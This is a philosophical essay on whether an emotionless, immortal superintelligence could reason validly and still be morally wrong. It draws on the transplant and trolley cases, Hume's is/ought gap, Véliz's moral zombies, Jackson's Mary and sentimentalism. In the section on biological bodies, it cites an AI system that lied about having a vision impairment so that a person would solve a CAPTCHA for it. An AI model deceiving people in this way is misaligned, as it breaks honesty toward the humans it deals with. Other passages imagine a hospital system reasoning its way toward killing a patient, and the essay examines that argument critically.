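# Whether a superintelligence without emotion, suffering or mortality could reason correctly and still be morally wrong

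## What it means to be logically right and morally wrong

A superintelligence is a system that reasons far better than the best humans in nearly every field. For more than two decades, philosophers have asked whether such a system would also judge right and wrong better than people do. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". Much of the disagreement is about that condition. Some people hold that ethics takes more than thinking, and that a machine that has never felt pain or pleasure, has no emotions and does not face death could reason without error and still reach mistaken moral conclusions. Others reply that moral understanding needs information and good reasoning, and that feelings often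 get in the way.

Whether a superintelligence could be morally wrong depends partly on how we define the term. Bostrom lists "general wisdom" among the things at which a superintelligence vastly outperforms the best human brains. If general wisdom includes moral wisdom, a superintelligence is right about ethics by definition. The question remains open only if we define superintelligence by reasoning ability and assume nothing about its moral views.

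### Valid and sound arguments

Calling a machine perfectly logical and also wrong can sound contradictory, partly because people often use "logical" to mean "reasonable", as the textbook chapter *Evaluating Deductive Logic* notes, and a reasonable machine would presumably not recommend a murder. Logicians use the word more narrowly. They call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, whether or not the premises are actually true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example with the premises that every toaster is made of gold and that anything made of gold is a time machine, and the conclusion that every toaster is a time machine. All three statements are false, but the argument is valid because anyone who accepted the premises would have to accept the conclusion. On the usual view, validity depends only on an argument's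 form, the pattern that remains when letters replace the words for particular things.

A sound argument is a valid argument with true premises, so its conclusion is always true. "Reason correctly" can mean to argue soundly or only to argue validly. A machine that argued soundly about morals could never reach a false moral conclusion, whatever it felt or didn't feel. But if its arguments were only valid, it could reach any conclusion, given suitable premises.

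### The transplant argument

The standard example comes from the philosopher Philippa Foot, and Judith Jarvis Thomson gave it in full in *The Trolley Problem* (1985). A surgeon has five dying patients. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and the fifth needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks whether he will give up his organs, and he answers, "Sorry. I deeply sympathize, but no."

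Suppose now that a computer system runs the hospital, and that it reasons as follows.

1. The hospital ought to do whatever saves the most lives.
2. Killing the young man and transplanting his organs is what saves the most lives.
3. Therefore the hospital ought to kill the young man and transplant his organs.

The system's argument is valid. Its form is "the hospital ought to do whatever is F; this act is F; therefore the hospital ought to do this act", and nobody would object to that form if the act were restarting a failed generator. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject a premise.

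The second premise is a factual claim, and in a real hospital it is very likely false. Bodies reject organs, secrets leak, and people who feared for their lives would stop coming in for check-ups. Philosophers therefore build the example to rule out these problems. Thomson's surgeon is so good that the organs always take. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's version, which Crooked Timber's *Counterintuitive intuitions* (2006) quotes, adds that the recipients will emerge healthy and that the source of the organs will remain secret. Real cases have no such guarantees, so some of what looked like moral error in a machine would turn out to be a mistake about consequences. Better information corrects that kind of mistake, and a superintelligence would presumably make it less often than a surgeon does.

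Given the stipulations, only the first premise is open to dispute. Some philosophers, the act consequentialists, accept it. Kamm (2024), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, describes them as believing that, insofar as the survival of more people is the greater good, it is always right for anyone to bring it about. Their opponents, the nonconsequentialists, use the transplant case to argue against the premise. They reason that the hospital ought not to kill the young man, that killing him would save the most lives, and that it is therefore false that the hospital ought to do whatever saves the most lives. This argument is also valid. Logic establishes that a person cannot consistently accept both premises of the original argument and deny its conclusion, but it does not determine which of these three positions to give up. The hospital system and its critics can therefore disagree about whether to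 kill the man without either side committing a fallacy.

Thomson's own proposal shows how hard it would be for the designers to replace the premise with a better one. She agrees with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin that rights "trump" utilities, meaning that producing the most good is not enough to justify infringing someone's right. But a flat ban on killing one to save five seems too strong. In another of her cases, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Thomson thinks it is permissible for the bystander to throw the switch, even though the numbers are the same as in the hospital case. A system that considered only the number of lives saved would have to treat the two cases alike.

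A rule about killing as few people as possible does no better. Thomson imagines that the surgeon himself poisoned the five patients, so he will have killed five people if they die but only one if he operates. She still thinks he may not operate. She eventually suggests that a person may redirect an existing threat from five people to one, provided that the means of redirecting it do not themselves infringe that one person's rights, or at least not any stringent right. That rule fits the cases, but she admits that she does not find it clear why the exemption should exist. A hospital system that adopted the rule would leave the young man alone. Its reasoning would be as valid as before, but it would rest on a premise that Thomson could not fully explain.

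Refuting the first premise would not prove that the killing is wrong either, because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The refutation removes one reason for thinking that the hospital ought to operate, but the claim that it ought not to operate needs separate support.

### Why facts alone give no "ought"

Perhaps a superintelligence could learn so much about the world that it could deduce the right act from the facts alone, without a moral premise. The best-known objection to this idea is a paragraph by the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, at the end of *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume noticed that writers on morals begin with statements about what is or is not the case, and then move without warning to statements about what ought to be. He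 objected that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that the writer must explain "how this new relation can be a deduction from others" that are entirely different from it.

We could replace the first premise of the hospital argument with every fact a machine could gather: the blood types, the chances of survival, how much the young man would suffer, how his family would grieve, and what share of the public would be appalled. The system could deduce from these facts that operating would leave four more people alive and that most people would condemn it. But none of these statements contains an "ought". To conclude what the hospital should do, the system needs another premise that connects lives, suffering or public opinion with what ought to happen.

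Philosophers often call the claim that "is" does not entail "ought" Hume's Law, after a passage that Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, counts among the most discussed in Hume's *Treatise*. *Hume on practical reasoning* notes that the interpretation of the passage is controversial. Hume used the claim to support his theory that moral judgement rests on feeling, but one can accept the claim without the theory. A philosopher who thinks that reason discovers moral truths can agree that every moral conclusion needs a moral premise, and add that reason can find some of those premises.

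A machine's moral starting point therefore has to come from something other than the facts it knows. Bostrom expected designers to specify a superintelligence's original motivations, and they might supply a moral premise in the same way. The premise might also come from training on human writing or from the system's own reflection. The system could then draw many valid inferences from the premise without making it any more likely to be true.

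### What a proof checker can certify

Hume mocked philosophers who expected morality to become as certain as geometry or algebra, because nobody had advanced "a single step" in demonstrating it. Algebra has since advanced. On November 23, 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant posed in the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes it as a central algebraic analogue of the still unsolved P ≠ NP problem.

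The theorem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables follow the same pattern with many more products, and the two formulas still differ only in their minus signs. The determinant has a shortcut that keeps the work manageable as the table grows, but the new proofs show that the permanent has none. Lance Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that by Anthropic's result, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a table with *n* rows must grow at least as fast as 2 raised to a constant multiple of (log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup>, which is faster than any fixed power of *n*.

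Both proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Lean is stricter than human readers. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of a well-known argument that relies on an inequality that fails for very short inputs. Mathematicians ignore those cases on paper, but Lean requires the author to handle them separately. Aaronson says that Lean certifies the new proofs well beyond what journals normally require, and it is hard to ask for stronger evidence that the conclusion follows.

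新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, points out that Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper, or whether someone has left out a premise or changed a definition, so people have to check. For example, the claim that the permanent is hard to compute is false unless it carries a condition that excludes number systems of characteristic 2. In those systems, addition and subtraction are the same operation, so the minus signs in the determinant make no difference. The permanent then equals the determinant, which is easy to compute.

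This leftover human task is usually small in mathematics, because mathematicians agree on what a permanent is and can check that the definitions are the usual ones. In the hospital case, the whole dispute is about this task. A programmer could write the transplant argument in Lean in a few lines, with the two premises as assumptions, and Lean would accept the conclusion. If the programmer instead entered a rule against killing patients who refuse, Lean would accept a proof that the hospital must not operate.

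Mathematicians also begin from axioms that no checker proves, as a defender of machine ethics may point out. But a mathematician can publish a theorem of the form "if these axioms hold, then this follows" and have a complete result. The hospital cannot act on "if we ought to do whatever saves the most lives, then we ought to kill him" without first deciding whether the "if" part is true. The recent proofs are strong evidence that AI systems can work out what follows from given premises, however long the chain, but they are very little evidence of how well such systems choose moral premises.

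### Three meanings of "wrong"

Suppose the hospital system announces its conclusion and people say it is wrong. They may mean that the conclusion is false, and that the hospital ought not to kill the young man regardless of what anyone thinks. This assumes that moral questions have correct answers. Hume likewise observed that a mistake of right, as opposed to a mistake of fact, "supposes a real right and wrong" independent of the mistaken judgement.

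Or they may mean that humans reject the conclusion. Thomson reports that everyone she asked about the transplant case said it would be wrong for the surgeon to operate. Her evidence is informal, but a survey could test the claim, and a machine could learn to predict the results without holding any moral view. Even universal rejection would not prove the conclusion false, because people have agreed before on moral views that their descendants found appalling.

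A third complaint is that the decision did not belong to the machine. This complaint can apply even when the act is permissible, as Thomson thinks it is in her trolley case. The workman on the side track did not offer his life for the five, she writes; "the bystander volunteered it for him". She suspects that the bystander wrongs the workman, though permissibly. She also grants that people may feel a difference between the trolley's driver, whom the company has made responsible for safety, and a private person who happens to be standing near a switch. A machine that nobody has put in charge is closer to the private person. Consent matters here too, because Thomson holds that any plausible theory of rights must let people waive them. If the young man had offered his organs, an objection based on his rights would be much weaker, although the count of lives would be the same.

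### Which machine?

People who worry about a superintelligence "without feelings" do not all have the same kind of being in mind, and an argument that works against one kind may not work against another. A being is phenomenally conscious, or simply conscious, if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that being. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Sentience and Moral Status* that writers use "sentience" sometimes for consciousness in general and sometimes for the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. The narrower meaning is the useful one here because it allows for a being that is conscious but not sentient.

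A philosophical zombie is an imagined being that functions exactly like a human but has no experience. It winces, complains of headaches and comforts its friends without feeling anything. In *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, Shepherd (2024) doubts that such a being is conceivable but grants that it is for the sake of argument.

Chalmers's philosophical Vulcan consciously sees, thinks and acts, but it feels no pleasure, pain or emotion. The name comes from *Star Trek*, though the show's Vulcans have emotions that they have learned to control, and can presumably feel physical pain. Chalmers argues that a philosophical Vulcan may still have goals, such as advancing science or helping those around it, because it judges them to be important. The philosopher David DeGrazia, whom Shepherd quotes, similarly imagines angels who have no feelings and do certain things simply because those things are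 right. Some philosophers reply that sophisticated thought always brings some feeling with it, if only a sense of effort or curiosity, which would make Vulcans impossible. Shepherd thinks human thinking is full of such feelings, but finds it difficult to defend the claim for all sophisticated thought. Most of this literature is about whether killing a Vulcan would be wrong, which is a separate question from whether a Vulcan could tell right from wrong.

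A system may also have functional emotions, which are internal states that affect its behaviour as emotions do, whether or not it feels them. For instance, a state that works like fear might make it cautious. A zombie has functional emotions by definition, while a Vulcan largely lacks them, since Chalmers says it will not display reactions such as anger and joy. Finding functional emotions in a machine therefore does not establish whether it feels anything.

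Finally, a machine might feel a great deal and be unable to die. Bostrom notes that artificial minds are software and that, hardware aside, an extra copy costs almost nothing to make. A mind with a thousand copies would survive the loss of any one of them but might still suffer. An argument that starts from mortality applies to this mind, but not to a Vulcan that runs on a single machine and will one day break down for good.

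### Five charges

Those who say that a superintelligence without feelings would go morally wrong may be making any of five charges, and they often make several at once. One charge can be true while another is false. For example, a machine might give the right answer about the young man but not care about it, or care about it but have no right to act on it.

- Lack of knowledge: a machine that has never suffered does not know what suffering is like, and so misses part of why it is wrong to cause it.
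- Lack of moral judgement: when the machine calls an act wrong it is not making a moral judgement at all, because moral judgements depend on feelings that it does not have.
- Lack of a stake: nothing can go well or badly for the machine itself, so it has nothing to lose in the matters that it judges.
- Lack of motive: the machine could know what is right and have no inclination to do it, since, according to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
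- Lack of standing: even if the machine's conclusion is correct, it has no right to decide the matter for the people who must live with the result.

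## The view that one must have felt pain to understand why causing it is wrong

Some philosophers think that a hospital system that had never felt pain would lack something it needs to treat people rightly, even if it had complete information about what every nerve does during a burn. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) defends a strong version of this view. She argues that only a being that has felt pain can understand what it means to inflict it, and that algorithms therefore cannot be moral agents, however well they behave.

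### Moral zombies

Moral zombies are a variant of the philosophical zombie. They would act exactly as human moral agents do, giving to charity, standing up for the vulnerable and sometimes betraying their friends, but they would feel no pain, pleasure, guilt or empathy. They could do good and harm, but so can hurricanes, as Véliz points out, and nobody thinks a hurricane is a moral agent. She therefore asks whether moral zombies could act for moral reasons and be responsible for what they do.

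1. To understand what it means to inflict pain, a being must have experienced pain.
2. A being that cannot feel cannot value anything.
3. A being that cannot value anything cannot act for moral reasons.
4. A moral agent must understand what it does to others and be able to act for moral reasons.
5. Moral zombies and algorithms cannot feel.
6. Therefore moral zombies and algorithms are not moral agents.

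The argument is valid and reaches its conclusion by two routes, both of which a critic has to block. The first is that a being that has never felt pain does not understand what it is doing when it hurts someone. The second is that a being that feels nothing cares about nothing, and so has no moral reasons to act on. Véliz requires sentience and not just consciousness, so both zombies and Vulcans would fail the requirement.

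To support the claim about knowledge, Véliz describes sentience as the basis of an "internal moral lab". When we consider doing something that might injure someone, we remember what pain feels like, and we may flinch or feel our stomachs contract. She thinks we can empathise with pain we haven't felt ourselves, as someone who has never given birth can with a woman in labour. In a footnote, Véliz considers a person who is persuaded by philosophical arguments to give money to relieve poverty. To be moved by those arguments as reasons, she thinks, the donor needs a "visceral sense" of what extreme poverty might feel like, but can get it by extrapolating from other suffering.

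Véliz says that for an AI that feels nothing, values can at most be "items on a list", perhaps each with a numerical weight. Here she follows Hume, who thought that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally. She also quotes the philosopher David Shoemaker, who holds that a being that cannot feel would by definition be unable to care. But if that is true by definition, we learn little from it about how such a being would behave. Chalmers's Vulcan may not "care" about anything in Shoemaker's sense, but it still acts on its judgements about what is important.

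### Reasons and instructions

Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with her groceries and offers to carry them, as a kind person would. Véliz argues that the weight of the bags is an instruction for the robot, not a reason. A moral agent's reasons matter to it because it understands their moral significance. The robot has no desire to spare the woman's arms and no idea what aching arms feel like.

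The difference becomes more important when the task itself is bad. Véliz gives the example of for-profit colleges in the United States, whose expensive diplomas, she reports, leave graduates with no better job prospects than people who never went to college. The colleges' algorithms search the poorest postal codes for people who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. A human recruiter might wonder whether this is right and resign, which the algorithm cannot do. Véliz grants that genes and culture also program people, in a way. But a person with a religious upbringing may come to feel dissatisfied and change her life, whereas an algorithm has no feelings to help it modify its programming.

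The college's algorithm in this example has two defects, since it feels nothing and cannot question its goal. The systems Véliz had in mind in 2021, such as spam filters and chess programs, had both. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons. That no longer describes AI well, because a user can now tell a language model that its plan would hurt someone, and the model will often drop the plan and explain what was wrong with it.

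Véliz could reply that the model is still only following instructions, because she suspects the same of moral zombies. If someone asks a zombie to get off their foot because it hurts, the zombie will step off. But Véliz thinks it is unclear whether a zombie that has never felt pain is responding to that reason. This reply is consistent, but it makes the distinction between reasons and instructions depend entirely on feeling, so the distinction can't be separate evidence that feeling is necessary.

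### Better behaviour and greater intelligence

A functionalist about morality would say that a machine is a moral agent if it acts like one, which means responding appropriately to moral considerations, keeping harm to a minimum and changing its behaviour when people criticise it. Véliz doubts that any machine will match human moral judgement, because she thinks morality is more like a skill than a set of rules. A programmer might tell a machine not to make people cry, as a proxy for not making them suffer. But vaccinating a child is right even though it makes the child cry. If the programmer adds an exception for vaccines, the machine will still be following a proxy, which will fail in some case that nobody foresaw.

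Her other reply, which she considers more important, is that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and use them will escape blame. Locking up a robot would only look like punishment, since the robot does not value its freedom. Her argument may well be a good reason to hold designers responsible, but it would apply even to a machine that was never wrong, so it has no bearing on whether a machine's moral conclusions are true.

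The point about proxies bears on that question, and it is close to a claim Véliz makes about a classification by the philosopher James Moor. Moor separates machines that can identify ethical problems and work out solutions from "full ethical agents", which can do this and also have consciousness and free will. Véliz thinks that the two classes are one, and that only something sentient will identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. But her example assumes a machine that runs on a programmer's list of rules and exceptions. A superintelligence would know that tears are only a sign of suffering, and that a vaccinated child is better off. If it still relies on a proxy, the proxy has to be its idea of suffering itself.

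Véliz also thinks the word "drive" is misleading when applied to advanced AI systems. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that these systems will develop "basic drives" to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, which might suggest that they could easily develop moral motivation too. Human drives, Véliz argues, work through feelings such as hunger, while the machine's drives are goals that help it do what its designers made it to do. In her view, an agent can change what it does in response to reasons only if it can feel moved by them.

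The objection that matters most for a superintelligence is that present algorithms fail only because they are not intelligent enough. A chess program, for example, cannot give up chess for philanthropy because it can only play chess. Véliz answers that a chess program with moral objections to chess could at least switch itself off in protest. She adds that some psychopaths are highly intelligent, and she appeals to the orthogonality thesis, which implies that making a system more intelligent will not by itself make it care about anyone. These points show that intelligence is not enough, but the orthogonality thesis also allows an extremely intelligent system to have the goal of relieving suffering, whether or not it feels anything. The thesis therefore does not support the claim that feeling is necessary.

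A critic writing in French argues against this view using the example of groups. A company or a state has no feelings of its own, but people judge it guilty when it finances an ecological disaster or supports crimes against humanity. The critic relies on interpretivism, the theory that something is an intentional agent if we can make sense of its behaviour by attributing beliefs and intentions to it. We do this when we say that a philosophy department wants to attract good researchers. The critic argues that if groups can be moral agents in this way, some algorithms can be too.

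One could answer that a group's agency is really that of its members. The critic replies that interpretivism attributes the intention to the group itself. Even so, everyone on a company's board has felt pain and can draw on that when the board decides. The example therefore does not show how well a group would decide if none of its members had ever felt anything. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues more generally that the capacities needed for moral agency do not require consciousness.

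### The scientist who has never felt pain

The idea that experience teaches something no description can convey is much older than the debate about AI. Its best-known defence is Jackson's *The Qualia Problem* (1982). Jackson imagines Mary, a brilliant scientist specialising in vision, who has spent her life in a black and white room, studying the world through a black and white television monitor. She acquires all the physical information there is about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. Jackson thinks it obvious that she will learn something about what seeing colour is like when she is let out. Since she already had all the physical information, he concludes that there is more to know than that, and that physicalism, the theory that everything is physical, is false.

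Jackson says that the same argument works for bodily sensations, and "the hurtfulness of pains" comes first on his list of what physical information leaves out. We can therefore imagine a second Mary, who has never felt anything unpleasant but knows every physical fact about pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, "physical" here covers how brain states, injuries and behaviour affect one another, and even the results of psychological experiments, provided that the descriptions leave out how things feel. So when this Mary burns her hand one day, she already knows how hard people try to avoid each kind of pain and what they will give up to make it stop.

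Mary presumably learns something, but Véliz's argument succeeds only if she needed to learn it to understand why burning people is wrong. Jackson does not claim this, because he is arguing about what the world contains. Kahane (2010) comes much closer in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, where he argues that a person who first experiences pain gains new normative knowledge, which is knowledge about what there is reason to do. He uses this against internalist theories of practical reason, which hold that a person's reasons depend on what already motivates that person.

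This is plausible up to a point. After her first burn, Mary may well say that she now sees why people mind burns so much. But she already believed that burns are bad and that inflicting them is wrong, because everyone she had read said so and nothing in their behaviour suggested otherwise. She seems to have gained moral understanding, a grasp of why the act is wrong. A student gains something similar when she first follows the proof of a theorem she had taken on trust, though she may have applied the theorem correctly for years.

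The burn does not give Mary a complete argument either. *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters*, a 2024 article about measuring pain, applies Hume's point about "is" and "ought" to pain, noting that one can argue that its presence does not in itself imply that anyone should act. Mary still needs the premise that she ought not to make others feel what she felt. A torturer has felt pain too, and may use his memory of it to torture more effectively. Véliz can accept this, since she claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, and suggests that moral emotions such as guilt and compassion may also be necessary.

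Philosophers disagree about whether Mary was missing a fact. Jackson originally held that she was, and that the fact was not a physical one. Others think she gains only an ability, such as being able to imagine or recognise the experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most physicalists think instead that she comes to know an old fact in a new way. Similarly, suppose John is in Amsterdam but has forgotten that he is John and believes he is in Venice. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he recovers his memory he learns where he is, but many philosophers would say he has not discovered any new fact about where people are.

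If most physicalists are right, a machine that has never felt pain could still know every fact about pain that a sound moral argument needs as a premise, although it could not think about those facts as a sufferer does. Jackson later became a physicalist, as the title of The Philosophers' Magazine's *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* indicates.

Someone who has had an experience may also fail to recognise when other people are having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant of Mary named Marianna, who leaves the black and white room for a house full of coloured furniture and abstract paintings but has not yet seen the sky. She now knows what blue looks like, but she may still believe that the sky looks to other people the way a red slide looks to her. Similarly, a doctor who knows pain well may wrongly believe that a motionless patient feels none. Giving a machine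 the capacity to suffer would not by itself prevent that mistake.

### Three things to know about a pain

We can know that pain is bad, how bad one pain is compared with another, and what a pain feels like to the person who has it. Mary, in her painless room, lacked the third kind of knowledge. If a machine in her position gave the wrong verdict about a patient, it is not obvious that this lack would be the cause.

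Suppose the hospital system has to choose the standard treatment for an injury from two that work equally well. One causes two minutes of severe pain, which patients rate at 9 out of 10. The other causes a mild ache, rated 2, that lasts ten hours. The system multiplies each rating by the number of minutes. The severe pain scores 9 × 2 = 18 and the ache scores 2 × 600 = 1,200, so the system chooses the severe pain. If nearly everyone who has had both treatments would much rather have the ache, the system has made a bad choice on patients' behalf.

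The system knew that pain is bad, but this was not enough to choose between the treatments, because both hurt. It mistakenly treated a pain rated 9 as four and a half times as bad as a pain rated 2, when such ratings only put pains in order. Let *w* be the number of minutes of mild ache that are as bad as one minute of the severe pain. The two severe minutes are then as bad as 2*w* minutes of ache, and the other treatment involves 600 minutes of ache, so the severe treatment is worse whenever *w* is above 300. The system in effect assumed that *w* was 4.5, while the patients' preference implies that for them it is above 300.

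To correct the mistake, the system has to find out how bad the two pains are relative to each other. It can do that without feeling either, by asking people who have had both. It can also ask whether the tenth hour of an ache is worse than the first, since the calculation assumes that every minute counts the same. A doctor whose worst pain was a headache would also have to ask. A doctor who has had both treatments knows only her own value of *w*, from memory, and her patients may differ from her and from one another.

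Newborn babies and animals cannot describe what they feel, and a new drug may have effects that no patient has yet reported. In such cases, a judge who has felt things can extrapolate from those experiences. *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge* gives the example of a person who knows the tastes of avocado and raspberry and may be able to imagine a milkshake made from both without tasting it. Véliz's remark about childbirth relies on the same ability, but a machine that has never felt anything has no experiences to extrapolate from.

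I would expect a lack of experience to distort a machine's verdicts most here, but it is hard to say how much. A person's own pains may be a poor guide to those of a fish, and the machine can also use the evidence that scientists use, such as physiology and behaviour. Such evidence is never conclusive, because people can fake or hide pain. But *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters* compares outward signs of pain to a high fever, which is a sign of flu even though it does not prove that someone has it.

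Some disagreements would remain even if everyone knew the exact value of *w*. Suppose the choice is between two minutes of severe pain for one patient and one minute of mild ache for each of a thousand others. People who have felt both kinds of pain disagree about the moral question of whether the thousand aches can add up to something worse than the severe pain.

How much the machine is missing also depends on why pain is bad. Many published cases describe patients who report feeling pain but do not find it unpleasant, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Pain for Ethicists*. Many philosophers take the possibility of such cases to show that pain is bad only because people dislike it. If so, a machine could learn all about the badness of pain by finding out what people dislike and how strongly. Kahane's *Pain, dislike and experience* (2009) argues that the cases do not support this conclusion,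 and that pain may be bad because of how it feels. On this view, the machine would know the badness of pain only through pain's effects on people. It might still rank pains correctly, as someone with numb hands can use a thermometer to rank baths by temperature.

### Indifference as ignorance

The best argument that knowing what pain is like matters morally concerns people who do not care about the pain of others. In *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, Atiq argues that their indifference is a kind of ignorance. He uses an idea that Bertrand Russell made famous, knowledge by acquaintance, which means knowing a thing by being directly aware of it. A person with a headache knows the headache in this way, as well as knowing truths about it.

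Suppose Anna could feel Ben's pain, the very same pain and not just one like it, along with his aversion to it. Atiq argues that nothing in the experience would mark the pain as Ben's. Anna would be in pain and want it to stop. If she were also determined not to shut out her awareness of what Ben feels, she could get relief only by helping him. So if Anna is indifferent to Ben's suffering, there is something about it that she does not know. The case may not be entirely imaginary. Atiq mentions conjoined twins who share a band of neural tissue and both cry when one is hurt.

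If this is right, though, people lack this knowledge too. Atiq thinks it unlikely that anyone has ever been directly acquainted with another person's suffering. The best we can do is empathise, which makes us feel a distress similar to the other person's, and then have the courage to help instead of looking away. Empathy is only a rough substitute for the knowledge, but a machine without feelings could not have even that.

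Knowing what pain is like would mainly give Anna a wish for Ben's pain to stop. A machine that already has the goal of reducing suffering would try to stop it without that knowledge. Much of morality is also about things other than suffering. Atiq himself doubts that the importance of minimising suffering explains why we should not lie. In the transplant case, a surgeon could kill the young man under anaesthetic so that he felt nothing, and knowing what pain is like would do little to explain why the hospital may not take his organs.

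### Whether feeling needs a biological body

Véliz leaves open the possibility that robots will one day have values of their own. She says those values would come from sentience, which may require some kind of body. Stewart (2025) rules out this possibility in *The human biological advantage over AI*, an article in *AI & Society*. He argues that a meaningful system of ethics must come from a being with a biological central nervous system, which connects the mind to the physical world and lets it feel the results of its actions. On his account, we know that murder is wrong because of how we feel when we think about what the victim went through, not because of any calculation.

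Stewart argues that adopting human ethics and showing convincing empathy would not be enough for a machine. He compares such a machine to a psychopath, who can imitate empathy well enough to win a victim's trust and then exploit them without regret. His example is an AI system that needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to keep out bots. When the person asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. Stewart also warns that a machine able to rewrite its own software could abandon its ethics "in a single processing cycle", whereas evolution has built ethical impulses into human DNA.

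Stewart's comparison with psychopaths weakens his own view, because psychopaths have human DNA and a central nervous system that grew in the ordinary way. If they lack what ethics requires, then biology does not guarantee it. Stewart also describes the psychopath as faking empathy in pursuit of a selfish goal, but a machine that feels nothing has no pleasures to pursue at other people's expense, though it might have some other harmful goal. The danger that a machine might rewrite itself is real, but it would be just as real for a machine that could feel.

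Stewart's case against building a machine that feels rests mostly on the complexity of living things. He quotes an estimate that one side of a single synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, contains about a thousand different proteins, and that fully analyzing their possible interactions would take about 2,000 years. He concludes that only growth from an embryo could reproduce a human being. He may be right, but this rules out a feeling machine only if feeling depends on all that molecular detail, which he asserts without argument. An artificial heart pumps blood without copying the proteins in heart muscle. Feeling may differ from pumping in this respect, but Stewart would need to show that it does.

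He adds that even an artificial nervous system would have to reproduce what evolution produced over three billion years, which he thinks would take a computer at least the size of the solar system. But he confuses building a nervous system with repeating its evolution. Engineers can copy a finished design without going through the failed versions that came before it.

The nearest thing to a direct argument is a thought experiment that Stewart takes from another writer, Wales. In it, someone simulates an entire brain with a pencil and a notebook, and the calculations are no more conscious than a student's physics homework has gravity. Many people will share that intuition, but some simulations do the thing they simulate. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator, for example, really does add. The thought experiment therefore works only if feeling is more like gravity than like addition,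 which is the point in dispute. Even then, it would count only against feeling in a software simulation of a brain, and would not show that an artificial body made of other materials could never feel.

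## The view that moral judgement rests on feeling

Hume thought that judging an act wrong requires disapproving of it, and that disapproval is a feeling. On his view, a machine that knew everything about pain, including how it feels, could not judge that burning a patient is wrong unless it also disapproved of the burning. A machine without feelings could therefore have every true belief about suffering and make no moral judgements. Theories that follow Hume are forms of sentimentalism, the view that moral judgements or moral facts depend on feelings such as guilt, anger and sympathy.

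### Reason and sentiment

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry* (1751), Hume gives reason a large role in moral judgement. We can work out what an action will lead to only by reasoning. This can be hard in questions of justice, because a single just act may do harm, and the benefit comes from everyone following the general rule. A hospital system that worked out how stealing organs would affect public trust would be doing this kind of reasoning. But Hume argues that if we did not care about the end, we would not care about the means to it either. He thinks only a feeling for the happiness of mankind can make us prefer the useful outcome to the harmful one.

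Hume supports this by elimination. Reason discovers either matters of fact or relations, so if reason alone discovers that an act is wrong, its wrongness must be one or the other. His example is ingratitude, in which one person helps another generously and gets ill will in return. The only fact we find in the ungrateful person's mind is ill will or indifference, and neither is always a crime. The relation between the two people's conduct is contrariety, since one does good and the other does ill. But someone who returns kindness for ill treatment stands in the same relation, and we admire them for it. *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* has a similar argument about wilful murder. However closely we examine the murder, he writes, we find only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts. We find the vice only when we look into ourselves and notice a feeling of disapproval.

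Hume also compares a child who murders a parent with a sapling that outgrows and kills its parent oak. He claims that the relations are the same in both cases, although nobody blames the sapling. An obvious reply is that the child chooses to kill. Hume answers that the choice only causes the act and does not change the relations. This is not convincing, because no tree can stand in the relation of intentionally killing its parent. But his opponents still have to explain why that relation is wrong. If they say that it breaks the rule of right, Hume accuses them of deriving the rule from moral relations and the moral relations from the rule. This is a good objection to anyone who has no other argument for the rule, but it does not show that no independent argument exists.

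Another of Hume's arguments bears directly on very intelligent machines. A geometer infers an unknown relation in a triangle from the known ones. But a man deciding whether to help his brother or his benefactor must already know all the facts and relations, Hume says, and once he does, "the understanding has no farther room to operate". He then feels approval or blame. Oedipus killed Laius without knowing that Laius was his father, a mistake of fact that more intelligence might have prevented. Nero knew everything relevant about his mother, Agrippina, when he killed her, so on Hume's view more intelligence would not have made him a better man.

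One could object that people keep reasoning after they know all the facts. Thomson stipulates every fact about the trolley and transplant cases and then spends many pages comparing them. Hume could reply that she is comparing her reactions to the cases and looking for a principle that fits those reactions. If so, a machine with no reactions could check her principle for consistency but would have nothing of its own to test it against.

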